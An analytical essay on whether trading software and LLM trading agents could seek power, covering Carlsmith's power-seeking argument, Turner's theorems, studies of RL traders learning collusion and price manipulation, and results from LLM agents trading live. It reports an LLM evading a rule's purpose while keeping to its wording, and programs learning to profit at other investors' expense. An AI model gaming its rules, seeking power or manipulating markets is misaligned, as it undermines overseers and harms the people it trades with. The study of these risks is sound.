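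Simons and Mercer used their profits from the fund's trading software to support opposing sides of American politics. Simons gave large sums to Democratic candidates, as well as billions of dollars to mathematics and science. Mercer and his daughter Rebekah supported Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and funded the conservative website Breitbart News and the political data firm Cambridge Analytica.

### A high ceiling

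The largest trading firms earn hundreds of times as much as the program in the example:

| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Trading revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion from April to June |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion from April to June |

Trading firms that are not banks made a combined $114 billion in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Sen reported for Reuters that Jane Street had passed JPMorgan Chase, which made $35.8 billion from trading that year. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* give quarterly figures for those two firms.

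These revenues are consistent with the square-root law because large firms trade many kinds of asset around the world and can use the same capital many times a day. Hedgeweek reported that Hudson River Trading had roughly $20 billion of trading capital at the end of one quarter in 2026. Its revenue from April to June was more than half that amount. Market makers also earn money when impatient traders accept their quotes, so part of the cost in the square-root formula is income for them.

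Profits also depend on market conditions. In the profit formula, earnings rise in proportion to trading volume, and volatility can matter even more for market makers. Davies (2026), in *Morning Coffee*, attributes their record year to prices that moved sharply up and down without a lasting trend. Market makers could buy during the falls and sell during the rises. By late November, Citadel Securities had matched its revenue for all of 2025. Funds that pick investments with mathematical models had a much worse year in the same markets, so advanced software did not guarantee good results.

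Some of the revenue came from investments rather than trading programs. Jane Street owns stakes in private companies, and Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that the rising value of these stakes lifted the firm's profits. Across all the non-bank firms, trading and investing with their own capital brought in $84.3 billion in 2025, while market making brought in $30.2 billion. The $84.3 billion includes gains on investments that people chose and may hold for years.

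A firm that earns more than its trading strategies can use has to pay out the excess or find another use for it. Besides its stake in CoreWeave, Jane Street invested early in the AI developer Anthropic and put money into Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the fund's investments fell sharply in July 2026 and that Jane Street lost about $15 billion that month. Bad bets on Asian shares added to the loss. A partner told colleagues that the firm's short-term strategies, by contrast, seemed more profitable than ever.

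Each strategy's profits are limited, but the firms keep growing because people find new markets, hire researchers and decide which strategies to expand. A trading program limited to its own strategy cannot do any of this.

### Turning profits into computing power

Computing power is the purchase most likely to change how much a trading firm can earn. It can give the firm a model that forecasts better, and profit rises steeply as forecasts improve. The firm can then spend the extra profit on more computers. Profits can grow this way even though extra capital does not increase the size of the most profitable trade in a share. Rivals' spending and the noise in market data still limit this growth.

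Trading firms are trying to grow this way. McMurray writes in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that machine-learning strategies dominate the market and that firms compete mainly over computing power. Jane Street has a data centre in Texas, and XTX Markets opened one in Finland in 2026. Hudson River Trading's head of AI, Iain Dunning, expects the firm's computing capacity to increase dramatically in 2027.

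The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer used its money to build general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the firm in 2015, and it began using deep learning for live trades in 2016. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. That December it apologised to clients for a run of losses, and the amount it managed later fell.

High-Flyer's clients kept the returns on their investments, after fees. The firm's income came from those fees and from its own capital, and Liang spent much of that income on computers. Around 2021 the firm built a cluster that eventually had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, far more than most Chinese companies had. High-Flyer bought the chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022.

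In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek to develop general-purpose AI, using High-Flyer's money and computers. He told the Chinese news site 36Kr that curiosity was a stronger motive than profit. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that came close to the best American models at mathematics and programming. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips than expected, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value, a record for a single day.

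High-Flyer's trading software contributed to this only by helping to earn the money. Liang and his colleagues, not the software, forecast the export controls, decided that language models would be important and hired DeepSeek's researchers. They could have spent the money on property instead. Even so, the case matters for the long-term risk from AI, because profits from software that could do little except trade helped to create models that can write programs, explain how businesses work and run as agents with many kinds of tools.

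### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried was a trader at Jane Street before he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. One of its first successful trades was to buy bitcoin in the United States and sell it in Japan, where the price was sometimes about 10% higher. The profit depended on how much money Alameda could move through banks each day, and the price gap had largely closed by early 2018. In 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers could trade cryptocurrencies.

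Bankman-Fried wanted to influence politics and the development of AI, and soon began to spend on both. He was one of the largest donors in the 2022 American midterm elections, with about $40 million in publicly reported donations. A group he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked on preventing pandemics, but Flynn lost the primary.

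In 2022 Bankman-Fried's companies also invested $500 million in Anthropic, for a stake of about 8%. The shares carried no voting rights, so he had a claim on the company's future value but no formal control over its decisions.

Much of the money was stolen. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. Alameda had taken billions of dollars from their accounts to repay lenders, make investments and buy property. Prosecutors said customers' money also paid for more than $100 million in political donations, some made in colleagues' names. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic shares for more than $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors.

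The theft makes this a poor example of trading profits turning into power. Alameda's trading did not earn enough to pay for everything Bankman-Fried wanted, so he took other people's money. But the case does show how much planning it takes to turn money into influence. He had to choose candidates, set up political groups, persuade companies to accept his investments and keep his colleagues' cooperation. Even though he had billions of dollars, one of his preferred candidates lost in a primary.

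### Can people supply the planning?

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Some critics think this focus misses a danger that could arrive sooner. A program that outperforms every human at its task can be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it can't plan or understand power, because its owner can do both. Together, the owner and the program have all three properties.

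Trading software can help to concentrate power even though it has no concept of power. In 2025, Jane Street earned more from trading than any American bank with only 3,500 employees, or about $11 million per employee. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities together made more than half of the $114 billion earned by non-bank trading firms. Software let a small number of people earn this much, and some of them have used their wealth to influence elections, scientific research and the development of AI.

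So far, this concentration has been limited. The $114 billion is revenue before salaries and other costs, and it equals only about 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output. Rival firms divide that revenue, and their owners want different things, as Simons and Mercer did. Because of market impact, an owner also cannot take over an economy just by giving an excellent trading program more money.

The objection would be much stronger for a program that could hack into computers or direct weapons. Those abilities can give an owner power over other people directly, whereas trading profits become power only when someone agrees to sell the owner something useful. Governments and companies can therefore limit what the owner can buy. For example, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic sold Bankman-Fried non-voting shares.

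Counting the owner and the program as a single system, so that Carlsmith's argument already covers this danger, stretches his definition too far, since he requires a system to automate its important tasks almost fully. It also hides a practical difference in how each can be controlled. If an owner uses trading profits to gain too much power, governments can respond with taxes, competition law, limits on political donations or prosecution. None of these would work directly on a program that had begun to seek power for itself, so its owner would have to restrict what it could do or turn it off.

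People who work together are also easier to expose. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him at his trial. They knew about the missing deposits because he needed their help to run the companies. An AI system that could do all the planning and administration itself would need fewer people who might refuse an instruction or go to the police.

The objection is therefore right that narrow software can make its owners powerful, but it does not show that the software itself has gained power. Owners can sell a trading program's computers, replace its model or spend all its profits on something unrelated to trading. To hold power itself, the program would need to have some control over the money after the trade and use that control in its plans.

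## Planning without strategic awareness

A trading program can take later orders into account when choosing its next one, so it may plan even if its model contains nothing outside the market. Carlsmith says the Go program AlphaGo similarly plans but lacks strategic awareness. He also counts MuZero as a planner because it learns a model of a game such as chess and uses that model to choose moves.

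### Which trading systems plan

Knight's router split orders and sent them on by fixed rules, without planning. It never compared the result of sending another order with the result of stopping.

An execution program of the kind Almgren and Chriss designed does plan, in a limited way. It compares selling schedules by their cost and risk, then carries out the one with the best score. The plan covers only a single order, but that is enough to meet Carlsmith's standard for planning. Treating the program as a planner also helps to predict its behavior, for example that it will sell faster if the firm enters a higher volatility.

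A market maker trained by reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It may have learned to map its inventory and the latest prices directly to a pair of quotes, without predicting what those quotes will lead to. Carlsmith leaves open the similar case of AlphaStar, which carries out long, flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft but may not represent their long-term consequences. Some experimental trading programs have an explicit planning step, and these qualify as clearly as MuZero does.

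| System | Does it plan? | What its model covers |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's router | No | Nothing, because it follows fixed rules |
| Execution program | Yes, for one order | Price impact, volatility and the time left |
| Market maker trained by reinforcement learning | Unclear | At most inventory, quotes and likely trades |
| Learning trader with a planning step | Yes | Prices and other traders' reactions |
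| AlphaGo | Yes | The Go board |
| MuZero | Yes | The game it is playing |

None of these systems could answer Carlsmith's two test questions about gaining computing power and resisting a shutdown. The execution program has no variable for computing power. Its model ends at the order's deadline and leaves out the possibility that someone will switch the program off earlier.

A learning program could learn a little about being turned off. Suppose its training simulator ends a session whenever losses pass a limit. The program earns nothing more in that session, so it learns to avoid this cause of shutdown by trading carefully. It still has no way to predict what would happen if it resisted the engineers, because none of its actions can resist them.

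### Protecting money without planning

Money is useful to a trading program inside the market because a larger account allows larger trades later. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a betting rule in 1956 that takes this into account. Suppose a gambler wins a bet with probability p, and a win pays b dollars for each dollar staked. The Kelly rule stakes this fraction of the gambler's money:

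f = p − (1 − p)/b

An even-money bet has b = 1. If the gambler wins 55% of the time, f is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10%.

This fraction maximises the average growth rate of the gambler's money, which is

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The table gives the result of starting with $1,000 and making 1,000 of these bets, of which exactly 550 win.

| Share of money staked each time | Money at the end |
|---|---|
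| 5% | $42,600 |
| 10% | $149,700 |
| 20% | $871 |
| 100% | $0 |

A program that maximised expected profit would stake everything on every bet, because each dollar staked gains ten cents on average. Its chance of having any money left after ten bets would be about 0.25%. The Kelly rule gives up some expected profit to avoid ruin and keep money for later bets. Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker, by contrast, quotes the same prices however much money it has.

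Building up resources and avoiding ruin are small versions of what Carlsmith expects from a power-seeking system. But a program can do both without strategic awareness, or even planning. It can estimate p and b for the current bet and apply the formula without predicting any later bet. Money's only use in the formula is to pay for more bets.

### Power in a small decision problem

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a formal definition of power that helps compare a program that can only trade with one that can also buy things. An agent's power in a situation is roughly the best score it can reach from there, averaged over many possible goals.

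Suppose each final outcome has a score drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each set of scores represents a different goal. If an agent can reach n outcomes, the best score among them averages n/(n + 1), so an agent that can reach more outcomes has more power.

Suppose a program can either keep its trading account open or lose all its money, which closes the account. It can finish the day owning shares, holding a short position or holding cash if the account is open, but only one outcome is possible if the account is closed. The program's power is 3/4 with an open account and 1/2 with a closed one.

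There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to these four outcomes. The highest-scoring outcome requires an open account in 18 of them and a closed account in six. A perfect planner would therefore keep the account open for three-quarters of these goals, even though none of them gives the account itself a score. Turner and colleagues proved more general results by rearranging scores in this way.

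Suppose we add an action called "buy computers" that leads to six new outcomes, such as training a better model or renting the computers to someone else.

| Situation | Power without the purchase | Power with the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Account open | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Computers bought | Not possible | 0.86 |
| Account closed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

There are now ten outcomes, and buying computers leads to six of them, so the best plan includes the purchase for 60% of goals. This percentage depends on the assumed number of new outcomes. If computers led to only one, the percentage would be 20%.

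A real trading firm scores its program on profit rather than on a randomly chosen goal, and that can be enough to make buying more computers worthwhile. According to the square-root law, a program that earns $75 million a year would earn about $25 million more if its forecasting edge grew by 10%. If the computers needed for this cost $10 million a year, buying them would add $15 million to profit.

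A planner scored on profit would buy the computers only if its model linked them to better forecasts. Without that link, its profit estimate would include the $10 million cost but none of the benefit.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems give little support to predictions of catastrophe. Power may help with most goals, but an agent can refuse to sacrifice its other goals to get it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent that does seek power may also stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

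He complains that many of the theorems prove less than the argument for catastrophe needs. He says Turner and colleagues show that agents would keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which is much less than seeking power over humanity. A defender of Carlsmith can reply that one theorem does not have to prove the whole argument. Carlsmith has separate premises for whether AI systems seek power and whether this grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A theorem about keeping options open could support the earlier premise, while the later one would need other evidence.

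Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, so they may show only that designers need to use some judgement. This objection is especially strong for trading systems, because firms choose both the score and the list of actions. Carlsmith's third premise addresses how hard the designers' task will be. That depends on how training works in practice, so the theorems cannot establish the premise.

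In the small decision problem, people can remove the threat by deleting the action "buy computers", which cuts the share of goals that lead to a purchase from 60% to zero. A program that can only send orders has never had such an action. Deleting actions causes a greater loss of usefulness for an agent whose owner wants it to use many tools.

Thorstad thinks the theorems describe agents that are implausibly wise and foolish at once. The agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but they are modeled with simple forms of reinforcement learning that cannot explain human thought. Great skill and great ignorance can coexist, as they do in trading programs, but a program that knows nothing outside the market is poorly equipped to overpower anyone.

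His last objection is that many of the theorems consider only agents with little moral understanding or motivation, whereas existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. This is not reassuring about a program trained only on trading profit. Its score does not include effects on the people it trades with, and experiments show how it can learn to profit at their expense.

### How trading programs learn to collude

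*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which learning programs took the place of well-informed speculators. In each round, two programs were told what an asset would be worth at the end of the round and chose how much to buy or sell. A noise trader also placed random orders. A market maker set the price after seeing the total of these orders, and a group of less informed investors then traded on the price alone.

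The programs face a conflict between individual and joint profit. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit that the programs buy raises the price by $1:

| Units bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 3 and 3 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

If each program maximises its own profit in the current round, both buy four units. They would earn more as a cartel buying three units each, but either could then gain at the other's expense by buying more.

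Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. Here a situation consisted of the previous round's price, the previous asset value and the current asset value. With 31 possible prices, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, each program's table had 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updated one entry:

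new value = 0.99 × old value + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

The programs began by choosing orders mostly at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest values. They could not communicate and had no information about who else was trading. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued each one until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

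When there was little random trading, the programs' profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or about 10% above the competitive level. In the example with the $12 asset, each program would earn the equivalent of $17.50.

The two programs kept their profits high with what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Both traded cautiously when the previous price had moved only moderately. After a larger move, they traded aggressively for a round or two, which reduced their profits, and then became cautious again. A program that bought too much in one round therefore lost money in the next.

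Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders after training. On average, an order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading. When the researchers retrained the programs without the previous price in their tables, the extra profit fell to zero.

The programs reached this strategy without reasoning about each other. Early in training, aggressive orders earned the most because the rival was trading at random. Once both programs traded aggressively, they reduced each other's profits and lowered their estimates of what those orders were worth. Through occasional random choices, they then learned that cautious orders did better after a moderate price move. Cautious trading produced another moderate move, which led them to trade cautiously again. Dou and colleagues describe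 this as pattern recognition and contrast it with human coordination, which relies on understanding why a deviation leads to punishment.

The programs also earned more than competitive profits when there was a lot of random trading, but for a different reason. An aggressive order sometimes coincided with random orders in the same direction and caused a large loss. The program then gave that order a very low value and stopped choosing it, so it had no later results to correct the estimate. But after a lucky gain, it repeated the order until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Both programs therefore traded too cautiously, which happened to raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

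Only the price-trigger strategy depended on future profits. When the researchers raised the weight on the next round from 0.05 to 0.95, collusion increased in markets with little random trading and hardly changed in those with a lot.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. His objection fits the noisy markets well, since each program made a mistake that helped the other. It is less convincing for the price-trigger strategy, in which the programs' reactions to past prices made competing costly. In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

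The experiment is stronger evidence that such strategies can arise than that they are common. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) argues that the results should carry over to real markets because programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in an experiment. But the simulated market may be unrealistic. At one round a second, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years of American trading hours. Firms can train programs faster in simulators, but then competing firms' programs would not have learned from each other.

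### Learned price manipulation

A trader can also profit by moving the price. Suppose a share starts at $100, and each trade moves the price, in dollars, by the square root of the number of shares traded. Buying eight shares one at a time costs $828 and raises the price to $108. The trader then sells four shares for $432, which lowers the price by only $2, and sells the other four for $424, making a profit of $28.

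The profit is $28 before temporary impact, and $4 if temporary impact costs $24 in total. If the price moved in proportion to the size of each trade instead, the first sale would lower the price by $4, and the same plan would lose $4.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a program could find such a strategy by trial and error. The simulated market had a similar weakness, and the program had no formula for how prices responded to trades. When volatility was moderate, the program found profitable manipulation even with little training data, and it outperformed a method that used the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from data. When volatility was low, those estimates were accurate enough for the formula-based method to do better, and when volatility was high, no method succeeded.

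The researchers made the discovery easier by requiring the program to start and finish with no shares. In their market, it could then profit on average only by manipulating the price. A program with other ways to make money might never discover manipulation. Still, the result shows that a program can learn a manipulative strategy without being taught it or told that manipulation is possible.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji then studied manipulation by several programs together. They gave their learning programs a planning step that accounts for how current trades will affect later prices. They also added positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

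Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the planning programs learned to create and exploit price bubbles. After good news, they bought together and pushed the price above the asset's real value. The positive-feedback investors also bought because the price was rising. The programs then sold together, at those investors' expense, and the price fell back.

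A bubble is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each program can gain by selling before the others. If no bubble forms, the programs can do little to penalise any program that failed to help create one. They overcame both problems with a more complicated version of the price-trigger strategy, again without communicating. The market became most unstable when positive-feedback trading was strong. According to Goldstein, programs without the planning step traded differently.

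These programs are agentic planners by Carlsmith's definition because they choose trades for their effect on later prices. If the positive-feedback investors represent real ones, the programs also have a little influence over people, but it works only through prices and can only make them trade. The programs' model does not include computers or engineers who might turn them off.

### When the reward already contains the behaviour

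Other studies begin with programs that have more suggestive names. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Each program could keep its money in cash, invest half of it or invest all of it. The researchers rewarded all three for returns, then added something different for each:

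- The arbitrageur lost points for volatility and frequent trading.
- The manipulator gained points for frequent trading.
- The herd-follower gained points for following recent price trends.

The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, but these were short. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. One version of the arbitrageur avoided the penalty for volatility by never investing in two of the three currencies.

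The researchers rewarded the manipulator directly for rapid trading, and its trades could not move prices, so it did not discover manipulation. Apart from the program's own position, its only inputs were price measures and the time of day. The experiment mainly illustrates how closely a program's behaviour can follow its reward. It was a pilot with one training run for each setup, so even the differences in losses are only suggestive.

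Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, used a mathematical model to work out what happens when such programs do move prices. Suppose herd-followers push the price by β in the direction of its last move, the next move continues in that direction with probability q, and a complete trade costs a fee κ. The average profits are then

- βq − κ for a trader who joins the herd
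- −βq − κ for a trader who bets against it.

If β is 0.5%, q is 84% and κ is 0.1%, joining the herd earns 0.32% per trade and betting against it loses 0.52%. Programs that learn from profit therefore tend to join, which makes price trends last longer.

A market full of herd-followers has the same volatility and trading volume as a market with equally many traders who trade against each price move. But with β as large as the typical effect of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the herd-following market and 1.2 in the other. To tell the two markets apart, a supervisor has to check whether price falls tend to follow earlier falls.

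### Would more market data produce strategic awareness?

Programs can learn to react to rivals, exploit other investors and move prices without representing power outside the market. A large enough model might still learn about the wider world from market data, because prices respond to wars, elections, interest rates and the demand for computer chips. A model that represented these causes could make better forecasts, so training would favour it. Language models learned much of what they know about the world in a similar way, by learning to predict text.

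A forecasting model can represent the demand for chips without representing what it could do with chips of its own. Market data does not contain examples of what happens when a trading program buys computers or resists its engineers. Training would be unlikely to produce this knowledge anyway, because it would not help a program that can only send orders.

No trading firm has reported that a forecasting model developed plans about its own computers or its shutdown. This is further evidence that these models don't make such plans, but it is weak because firms reveal so little about them.

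More market data is more likely to teach a program about the controls on its trading than about the world outside the market, especially if its training records include orders that a risk system blocked. Knowing more about the controls would make the program harder to supervise, but it would still have no concept of what it could gain outside the market.

Training on text leads to strategic awareness much more directly, because a language model learns what money can buy before it makes any trades.

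## How LLM agents have traded so far

In most trading tests so far, LLM agents could spend money only on shares, currencies or cryptocurrencies, and they usually lost some.

### From a prompt to an order

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the research company Nof1 explained in detail the trading loop its agents used in Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded $10,000 of real money. The models traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. These contracts follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. They also allow leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money put up. With leverage of 20 times, $1,000 supports a $20,000 position, so a 1% price move gains or loses $200.

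Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model a new prompt. One part explained the fees, how to size a position and how to format an order. The rest was data in text form, including recent prices, trading volume, and the agent's cash and open positions. The model wrote its reasoning and then an order, which the software passed to the exchange.

On the morning of 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259, and bitcoin cost about $108,000. The model wrote that bitcoin was gaining momentum and ordered 0.62 bitcoin at 20x leverage, a position worth about $67,000, or more than six times the account. The order included a stop-loss at $106,361, a target of $111,000 and a confidence score of 0.72. Over about the next 16 hours, the model reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time. Bitcoin then reached the target and the position closed automatically, for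 a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

The model could only buy, sell short, hold or close a position. It had even fewer possible actions than a program connected to Nasdaq, whatever it knew about banks or cloud computing.

Other agents collect their own information. In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave theirs tools to check prices, search the web, read financial news, do calculations and trade. The agent starts with current prices and its own holdings. It calls a tool, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or places an order. If it tries to spend more cash than it has, the software rejects the order and the agent has to reconsider.

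One of these agents, running on DeepSeek-V3.1, found a post by Donald Trump on 10 October 2025 that threatened "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods. It cut its technology shares from about 99% of the portfolio to 70% and bought shares in PepsiCo and an electricity company. The Nasdaq index fell more than 3% that day, and the agent avoided part of the loss.

A conventional trading model receives a fixed list of numbers, so it can respond to such a post only if someone has built a program that turns news into one of those numbers. An LLM agent can read the post directly, but it can also misread data that a conventional program would handle correctly. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order even though the prompt stated the order, so they mistook rising prices for falling ones. Models also hesitated when the prompt used "free collateral"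 and "available cash" for the same amount.

LLM agents also differ in speed. They take seconds or minutes to decide, so they cannot compete in races that last a few microseconds. They have to profit from slower price movements.

Agents also differ in what information they keep between decisions. In Alpha Arena's first season, each prompt included open positions and the plans for closing them, but no history of earlier decisions. Other designs save notes or past trades and add them to later prompts.

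### The DX Research Group's two fleets

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of LLM agents' trading. They work for DX Research Group, which built and runs both platforms they studied. This gave them records that outsiders lack, but also a commercial interest in the results. They report heavy losses and have withdrawn three of their earlier findings, so they do not seem to have hidden bad news.

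In the first fleet, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts. An agent traded each account for 21 days in February and March 2026, choosing among 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on jokes. All the agents ran on the model Qwen3-235B. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by almost 5% before an agent could buy and sell it without a loss.

Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account returned 0.49 times the money its owner put in. The agents often acted together. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour.

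The second fleet began trading perpetual futures on Hyperliquid in June 2026. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on how they are counted, and about 100 were active at a time. Most had paper accounts, which start with an imaginary $10,000 and trade at real market prices. A few users traded real money. Nearly all the active agents ran on one model, Qwen3.7-Plus.

Barton and colleagues compared this fleet with ordinary Hyperliquid traders with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000. In the four days to 15 August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, and the human-run accounts did so on 50%. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the ordinary accounts were in profit.

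Chance could easily explain the gap of nine percentage points in win rates, because the 353 trades the agents completed in those four days were not independent. Trades on the same day share the same market movements, and Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. If the trades had been independent, chance would rarely have produced a gap that large.

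The losses over a longer period are more convincing. Between 8 June and 26 July, the fleet lost $217,000 after fees, most of it simulated money in paper accounts. Without fees, it would still have lost $148,000. The loss would probably have been larger if all the trading had been real, because the paper accounts didn't include market impact or some of the exchange's charges.

### Leverage that ignored risk

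The agents in the second fleet usually chose leverage of five times, however risky the asset was. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. Three of the groups show the pattern:

| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 times | 0.7% | −0.11% |
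| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 times | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | 5 times | 4.3% | −0.98% |

An exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) a position when losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. At five times leverage, this happens when the price moves a little under 20% against the position.

Markowitz's formula sets the size of a position by dividing the forecast by the variance. With the same forecast, a position in an asset from the least volatile group would be about 32 times as large as one in an asset from the most volatile group. The agents instead took somewhat larger positions in the more volatile assets.

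Liquidations made up 74% of the fleet's gross losses, and 62% of liquidations came from a single configuration, in which owners had chosen a trend-following strategy and the highest trading frequency. About 11% of positions came from this configuration, and roughly 18% of those ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

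The agents were also bad at deciding when to sell. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, but almost half of these closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing liquidations. None of the 16 such rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

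### Settings, displayed lists and written instructions

Owners on both platforms controlled their agents with five sliders, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification, and could also write a strategy in ordinary language. Barton and colleagues conclude that the sliders and the surrounding software shaped the agents' behaviour more than the written strategies did.

Their best evidence comes from the second fleet, whose prompts displayed nine assets: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded. Agents could trade about a hundred assets, but 46.5% of their new positions were in the nine displayed, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

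To test whether the displayed assets were just better choices, the researchers compared the third-biggest riser, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which was not. These two are usually very similar, yet agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for agents' tendency to prefer higher-ranked assets, being on the list raised an asset's chance of selection by about 75%.

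The evidence on written strategies is more mixed. In the first fleet, an agent with the lowest activity setting and insistent instructions to trade traded more than its setting implied, but the slider still limited its trading. In the second fleet, written instructions often overrode the frequency slider. When an owner specified a leverage in writing, the agent usually followed it closely. Written instructions can therefore strongly affect an agent's trading when they are specific and the software leaves the choice to the model.

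Asking the agents to think about danger did not help. In 45% of the turns when they opened a position, they stated how far the price could move before liquidation, then chose their usual size. Of these positions, 5.8% were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues recommend having the software that sends orders set the leverage and lower it automatically when volatility rises.

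Memory caused problems too. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, although losing agents may have had more to write about.

In a test before Alpha Arena, Nof1 found a model evading an instruction. The rules let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then used another permitted action, which set a trading plan, and went back to holding. This followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose, much as a program might split an order to stay below a size limit.

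### Does a better model trade better?

Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 situations from their records to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. For each decision, they measured regret, the gap between the result of the model's choice and the best result available. Average regret was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The models differed much more in consistency. When the researchers repeated a situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90% to 95%. None of the models picked assets better than chance. The 416 decisions cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus.

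These situations came from only seven days, so the test could have missed a modest difference in skill. It also gave every model the same prompts from the same platform. A stronger model might do better if it could look for information itself or write programs to test its ideas.

### Other tests in 2025 and 2026

Several teams have compared models over shorter periods. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models. The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a currency-trading test called Agentic Trader. Two other benchmarks, StockBench and LiveTradeBench, appeared in late 2025. Nof1 followed its first Alpha Arena season with a round in which models traded tokens that track the prices of American technology stocks.

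| Test | Period | What the agents traded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | Cryptocurrency futures, with $10,000 of real money per model | Two of six models made money. Returns ranged from +22% to −63% |
| Alpha Arena, stock round | Two weeks from 20 November 2025 | Stock tokens, with $10,000 per model in each of four contests | Six of 32 results were profitable. The models lost about a third of the money |
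| Agent Market Arena | August and September 2025 | Two shares and two cryptocurrencies, simulated | The best agent made 40.8% on Tesla. Holding the share made 46.9% |
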